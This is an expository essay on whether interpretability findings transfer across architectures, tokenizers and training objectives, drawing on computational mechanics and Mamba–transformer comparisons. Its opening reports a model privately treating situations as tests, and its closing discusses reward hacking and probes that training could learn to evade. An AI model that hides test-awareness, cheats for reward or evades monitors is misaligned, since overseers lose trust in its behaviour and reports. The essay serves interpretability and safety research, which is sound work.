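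Some behaviour also has causes that no analysis of the training text would reveal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second model to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions showed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases with other methods. Like strict circuit analysis, this method requires looking inside one specific model.

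The advantage of the process-level theory is that researchers can work out what to look for before they start searching. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the search for circuits as still largely manual, with researchers starting from a behaviour and working backwards to the components. They instead derived the attention pattern from the source, using the constrained updates described earlier.

Predicting a result in advance also helps guard against false discoveries. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation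 against explicit alternatives. The theory isn't immune to this problem, since probes also recovered the Mess3 beliefs fairly well from untrained networks. But because the theory predicts an exact geometry, a researcher can measure how much training improves the match.

### Causal abstraction and epsilon-machines

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a simple model explains a complicated system. It requires a map $\tau$ that translates the network's internal states into states of the simple model; *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) sets out the formal definitions. The explanation is valid if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and making the matching change in the simple model:

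$$\tau\big(\text{network after change } \mu\big) = \text{simple model after change } \tau(\mu).$$

For the Even Process, the simple model has two states, A and B. If we replace a network's activations in state A with activations from state B, the network should predict a 1 with near certainty, as the simple model does when we move it from A to B. In a "constructive" abstraction, each variable of the simple model must come from a separate set of neurons. Belief coordinates are usually spread over many neurons, so a researcher would first have to find suitable directions in activation space.

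Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, argue that causal abstraction subsumes epsilon-machines. There is a straightforward sense in which this is right. Treat the entire history $u$ as the complicated system's state, and let the translation be the map $\epsilon$ from histories to causal states. Then

$$\epsilon(ux) = f(\epsilon(u), x),$$

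where $f$ is the epsilon-machine's transition for the token $x$. Adding a token and then translating gives the same result as translating and then following the transition. This is the unifilar property in different notation.

However, many other models satisfy the same equation. In the Even Process, the exact number of 1s since the last 0 satisfies it, and so does the whole history. Only the causal states also follow the rule that two histories share a state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every future. Causal abstraction is therefore a good test of whether a network implements a given model, but the model has to come from elsewhere. Computational mechanics derives one from the data, though a particular network may not implement it.

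Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty measures of explanatory quality on ten simulated systems with known explanations, along with deliberately broken versions of those explanations. The only measures that reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones were causal measures that also changed the parts of the system the explanation left out. Most experiments on belief geometry have not met this standard. Linear probes fall short because they only observe the network. Steering along the belief plane is a causal test, but a complete test would also vary the activations outside the plane and check that the predictions stay the same.

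### Two laboratories give up on complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while the need for partial answers had grown. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output reveals less. The team also investigates the causes of specific incidents. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable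 enough to be the main safeguard.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Neither decision is evidence for the process-level theory, because a monitor has to detect what one model is doing now, which the theory doesn't cover. But the decisions do make transfer a more practical concern. The method carries over to a new model, but the two language models that translate activations into text have to be trained again, since they start as copies of the model under study.

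In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable. Researchers had concluded otherwise partly because they could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that later architectural improvements made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data. If this holds up, the widely cited finding that most neurons can't be understood was largely specific to one old design.

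### Moving methods from transformers to recurrent networks

Many of the methods transfer with little change. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three techniques from work on transformers to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, and found that most of them worked. The techniques were: steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, decoding its provisional prediction at each layer, and probing for the correct answer in a model fine-tuned to give wrong ones.

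Even attention patterns have a counterpart in Mamba. Unrolling the recurrence $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\, x_s.$$

The product in front of $x_s$ is the weight of that earlier input in the current output, so a researcher can plot it like an attention weight. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and needn't sum to one.

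It is less obvious where a probe should read a recurrent model. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained small classifiers on sentence representations from a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The tasks included classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

| What the classifier reads | Sentiment, accuracy | Grammar, correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
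| Average of the outputs at all tokens | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| Outputs at the ends of 32-token blocks | 80.5% | 0.246 |
| Final recurrent state, averaged over its 16 channels | 79.0% | 0.000 |

With the recurrent state as input, the classifier labeled every sentence grammatical. Wagh and Singh explain that the states of different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so the classifier received a nearly constant input. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of state gave 79% accuracy on sentiment, where a constant input would give about 50%. The states must differ in ways that help a classifier with one task and not the other. Averaging the 16 channels also discards most of the state before it reaches the classifier. A failed probe on a new architecture may therefore mean only that the researcher probed the wrong part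 of the network or compressed its state badly.

### Do the features and circuits match?

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size that used the same tokenizer and training text. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it.

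The average correlation between matching features in Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. Repeating the comparison with a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, in place of Mamba gave 0.76, and using a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did, but individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

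The comparison with a second seed makes this the best of the feature studies. Still, more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and features that match this closely usually respond to a single token. Two networks can easily share such features because the token is part of the input. Features with more complex meanings tended to match less well. Because both models used the same tokenizer and training text, the study doesn't show that features persist when either changes.

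Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. They measured overlap with the Jaccard score, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted a score above 0.35 as strong alignment, but chose that threshold after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.234 and 0.412. They left comparison with a random baseline to future work.

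Such a baseline could change the conclusion, because the score expected by chance depends heavily on how often the features fire. Two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens have an expected score of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.38 if $p = 0.55$ but only 0.005 if $p = 0.01$. The maximum of 0.412 is also suspicious, because a feature that responds to one particular token in both models should score close to 1, and Wang and colleagues found many such features.

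*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer, which is evidence against similarity. The similarity score was 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured when features are active, not what effects they have. Two features can respond to the same tokens and still lead to different predictions. A researcher has to intervene on them to find out whether they have the same function.

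The evidence from circuits is similarly mixed. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuits are structurally analogous to those in transformers, with one difference they call the off-by-one motif. Mamba's local convolution often delays writing a token's information into the recurrent state until the next position. Someone looking for the circuit at exactly the same positions as in a transformer would miss it.

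Models with the same architecture can learn different mechanisms. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes work in which two models with different initial weights learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. It also cites a study that found matches for only 1–5% of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. So before attributing a difference to a new design, a researcher should check how much the old design varies between seeds.

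### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader similarity. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They compared vision models with language models by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

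Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth, even when the representations have nothing in common. After the researchers corrected for this, convergence in the overall geometry mostly disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained, even across different kinds of input.

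In computational mechanics, by contrast, if two networks predict the same process perfectly, the process fixes their predictive vectors up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change which points are neighbours. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but after stretching the first coordinate threefold, (0, 2) is closer. The theory therefore doesn't require the networks to share neighbourhoods, and if they do, that would be a finding about training. The theory also doesn't predict that vision and language models will converge, because images and captions are different processes. The two models should share structure only to the extent that the same facts about the world help to predict both images and captions.

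### Sorting a finding before moving it

Because the evidence on transfer is uneven, it helps to identify what kind of finding it is before applying it to a new model.

| Kind of finding | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Follows from the token probabilities alone | Predicting the Even Process requires the parity of the 1s |
| Representation | Concerns how activations encode a distinction | A linear map recovers the Mess3 beliefs |
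| Mechanism | Names components and what they pass on | Two attention heads with opposite value vectors handle a negative eigenvalue |
| Training bias | Other solutions are as good, but training favours this one | Transformers keep separate beliefs about independent parts |

Published findings often combine several kinds of claim, which need to be separated first. For example, the title of Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper says that transformers represent belief-state geometry in their residual stream. Optimal prediction requires distinguishing these belief states, which is a fact about the process. A linear map recovers them, which is a fact about the representation. This is also evidence of a training bias, because someone built a transformer by hand that predicts perfectly without this property. The finding that the belief states appear in the residual stream applies only to architectures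 that have one.

The next step is to list what the new design changes. New layers don't change the process that generates the data, so its causal states and its best possible loss at each context length still hold. Probes need refitting because the new network has its own coordinates, and a mechanism has to be derived again from the operations that the new layers allow. A change in width doesn't change the process either, but it affects how many distinctions the network can represent. A researcher should therefore recompute which distinctions a smaller network can do without and retest whether it still factors its beliefs. New data means a new process, so a researcher has to recompute everything and treat old circuits as hypotheses at most. A new objective can change which distinctions the network needs even when the process stays the same.

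Changing the tokenizer looks harmless, because the underlying text stays the same. But it can change how hard the memory is to update. Suppose a tokenizer turns each pair of symbols from the Even Process into a single token:

| Token | If the source is in A | If the source is in B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | probability 1/4, stays in A | impossible |
| 01 | probability 1/4, moves to B | impossible |
| 10 | impossible | probability 1/2, moves to A |
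| 11 | probability 1/2, stays in A | probability 1/2, stays in B |

The process still has two causal states and a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits. The entropy rate per token doubles to 4/3 bits because each token now contains two symbols. But the state updates are much simpler. With single symbols, a 1 flips the state, which a linear layer with only positive decay factors can't do reliably. With pairs, 00 and 10 set the state to A, 01 sets it to B, and 11 leaves it unchanged. Positive decay factors are enough for these updates, since a value near 1 keeps the old state and a value near 0 erases it. So a conclusion such as "Mamba cannot track this process" can depend on the tokenizer. Real tokenizers merge strings of different lengths, so the effect on text would be less clear-cut.

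After sorting and recomputing, a researcher retests whatever the theory doesn't settle. The retest should include an untrained version of the new network, a probe given only the last few tokens, and a copy of the old network trained from a second seed. If the two copies of the old network differ as much as the old and new designs do, the architecture probably isn't the reason for the difference.

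### Replacing attention with state-space layers

If a laboratory replaces every attention layer with a state-space layer but keeps the tokenizer, data and objective, all the process-level findings carry over. One argument becomes stronger, because a pure state-space model can't attend to earlier tokens as a transformer can, so the proof for recurrent networks applies to it. The proof concerns everything the model carries forward, which is the recurrent states of all layers together with the few recent inputs that the convolutions store.

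The argument also weakens for hybrids of recurrent and attention layers. A single full attention layer gives later positions access to earlier ones, so the recurrent states no longer have to carry all the information needed for prediction. A probe that succeeds on a pure state-space model could therefore fail on the recurrent layers of a hybrid with the same loss.

The off-by-one motif shows how a probe can fail even when the information is there. Suppose a state-space layer tracks the Even Process correctly, but its recurrent state is one token behind. A probe on that state must predict whether the source is in A or B now. A source that was in B must now be in A, but one that was in A, as it is two thirds of the time, is now equally likely to be in either. The best prediction is therefore right two thirds of the time, no better than always predicting A, so the probe appears to find nothing.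 Adding the current token to the probe's input determines the answer, and a linear probe is enough to recover it. A researcher should therefore probe the recurrent state together with the current input before concluding that the beliefs are missing.

The mechanism has to be derived again for the new design. A transformer needs a second attention head for Mess3 when the process's eigenvalue is negative. A state-space layer has no direct counterpart to that head, and the signs of its decay factors matter instead. The tendency to represent separate beliefs about independent parts also needs retesting, because recurrent networks showed it less strongly than transformers did.

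### Replacing next-token training

In multi-token prediction, a network has several output heads and predicts the next token and one or more later tokens from each position. The process and its causal states don't change, but the final vector at each position may have to contain more information. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, the contexts 01 and 10 give the same next-token probabilities, so next-token training lets the final vector merge them. But the token after the next one is always 0 after 01, and is 1 with probability 3/4 after 10. A network with a second head must therefore still distinguish the two contexts in its final vector.

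More heads don't always have this effect. In Random-Random-XOR, the contexts 001010 and 001011 differ in how the next two bits depend on each other, but after either context, each later bit taken alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. However many heads there are, they don't need this distinction if each predicts a later token on its own. A head that reads the final vector and also receives the actual next bit would need it. So one has to check exactly what the heads predict before expecting multi-token training to produce richer representations.

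Diffusion changes the task more. In masked diffusion, a common form for text, training hides a random selection of tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Because the network sees part of the future, causal states are no longer the right minimal description. For a hidden token $x$ in a GHMM, the string formula gives

$$\Pr(x \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \propto \eta_{\text{left}}\, T^{(x)}\, \zeta_{\text{right}}, \qquad \zeta_{\text{right}} = T^{(y_1)} \cdots T^{(y_n)} \mathbf{1},$$

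where $\eta_{\text{left}}$ is the familiar predictive vector and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens on the right. If some other position is hidden as well, the summed matrix $T$ takes the place of that token's matrix. A researcher should therefore look for two vectors, one for each side. In the Even Process, the network needs the parity of the 1s back to the previous 0 and also the parity of the 1s up to the next one.

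The derivation for a single attention layer changes in the same way. Mess3 behaves identically in both time directions, so a token $n$ steps ahead supplies the same kind of correction as one $n$ steps back, with both shrunk by $0.55^n$. A diffusion transformer that adds up separate corrections should therefore have attention weights that decay at the same rate on both sides. An experiment could easily test this prediction.

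A model that predicts each next token perfectly also generates whole sequences with the right probabilities, but this theorem doesn't carry over to diffusion models that fill in several tokens in one step. Even if such a model predicts each missing token perfectly, its sequences may have the wrong probabilities. Suppose two symbols of the Even Process are missing between two 0s. They must be either 00, with probability 1/3, or 11, with probability 2/3, so the correct prediction for each position is a 1 with probability 2/3. But if the model samples the two positions independently, it produces 01 or 10 with probability 4/9, and neither can occur in the Even Process.

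### Adding reinforcement learning

So far, the network has had no influence on the data. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, the environment responds, and the response becomes part of the model's next input. A language model's actions may be messages or computer commands, and its observations may be a user's replies or the contents of a file. Because the probability of the next observation depends on what the model does, a single distribution over token sequences no longer describes the environment.

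A transducer is the version of a hidden Markov model that takes inputs. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, define it by a set of memory states and the probabilities

$$T^{(y \mid x)}_{r \to r'} = \Pr(\text{output } y, \text{ new state } r' \mid \text{input } x, \text{ current state } r).$$

Such a description provably exists exactly when the system is non-anticipating, meaning that its outputs up to now don't depend on future inputs.

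An epsilon-transducer is the predictive version, whose states are classes of histories. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ of actions and observations are equivalent if

$$\Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h')$$

for every possible sequence of future actions. The classes and the transitions between them, which each action and observation determine, make up the epsilon-transducer. If there is only one possible action, it reduces to an epsilon-machine.

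The Even Process becomes a transducer if we add a choice between two actions. The action "run" lets the source take its usual step, and "reset" makes it emit a 0 and go to A:

$$T^{(0 \mid \text{run})} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
T^{(1 \mid \text{run})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
T^{(0 \mid \text{reset})} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

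A and B remain different causal states, because "run" gives different probabilities in each.

Baltieri and colleagues point out that a researcher can ask for three different models here. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions. A model of the agent predicts its actions from observations. A joint model predicts both together, for the particular agent and environment in question. Each has its own causal states, and they needn't agree. Suppose an agent simply alternates between "run" and "reset":

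| What just happened | State of the environment | Agent's next action | State in the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, observed 0 | A | run | 1 |
| Run, observed 0 | A | reset | 2 |
| Run, observed 1 | B | reset | 2 |

The environment model merges the first two rows, and the joint model merges the last two. After a run, it makes no difference to this agent whether the source is in A or B, because the reset comes next. A network trained only on this agent's experience could predict everything perfectly without distinguishing A from B at that point. A probe's failure to find the distinction wouldn't be evidence that the network predicts poorly, because the probe would be testing for the environment model's states instead of the joint model's.

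The theory requires even less of an agent trained to maximise reward. If the agent earns a point for every 0, it can maximise its reward by always choosing "reset", which takes no memory. Minimising prediction loss requires every distinction that affects the forecast, but maximising reward requires only those that call for different actions. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with the distinctions it learned from text, but training on reward alone does nothing to preserve those that don't affect its actions. The joint process also changes each time training changes the model's behaviour, so a researcher would have to recompute the process's causal states for each version of the model.

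Researchers have done little to apply this part of the theory to trained networks. Shai told Filan in 2024 that Simplex had not yet applied transducers to neural networks. Boyd and colleagues have since worked out how to split a large transducer into simpler parts, which could extend the work on factored beliefs. However, their method requires that outputs never affect later inputs, which rules out reinforcement learning.

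For now, studying the trained model directly is more practical. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating at the task, and describes probes that detect the signal. No analysis of the pretraining text could have predicted where that signal would be. The finding is established only for the models studied, and further reinforcement learning could change the signal, the cheating or both. The risk would be greatest if a laboratory included the probe's output in the reward, because training could then favour forms of cheating that the probe doesn't detect.
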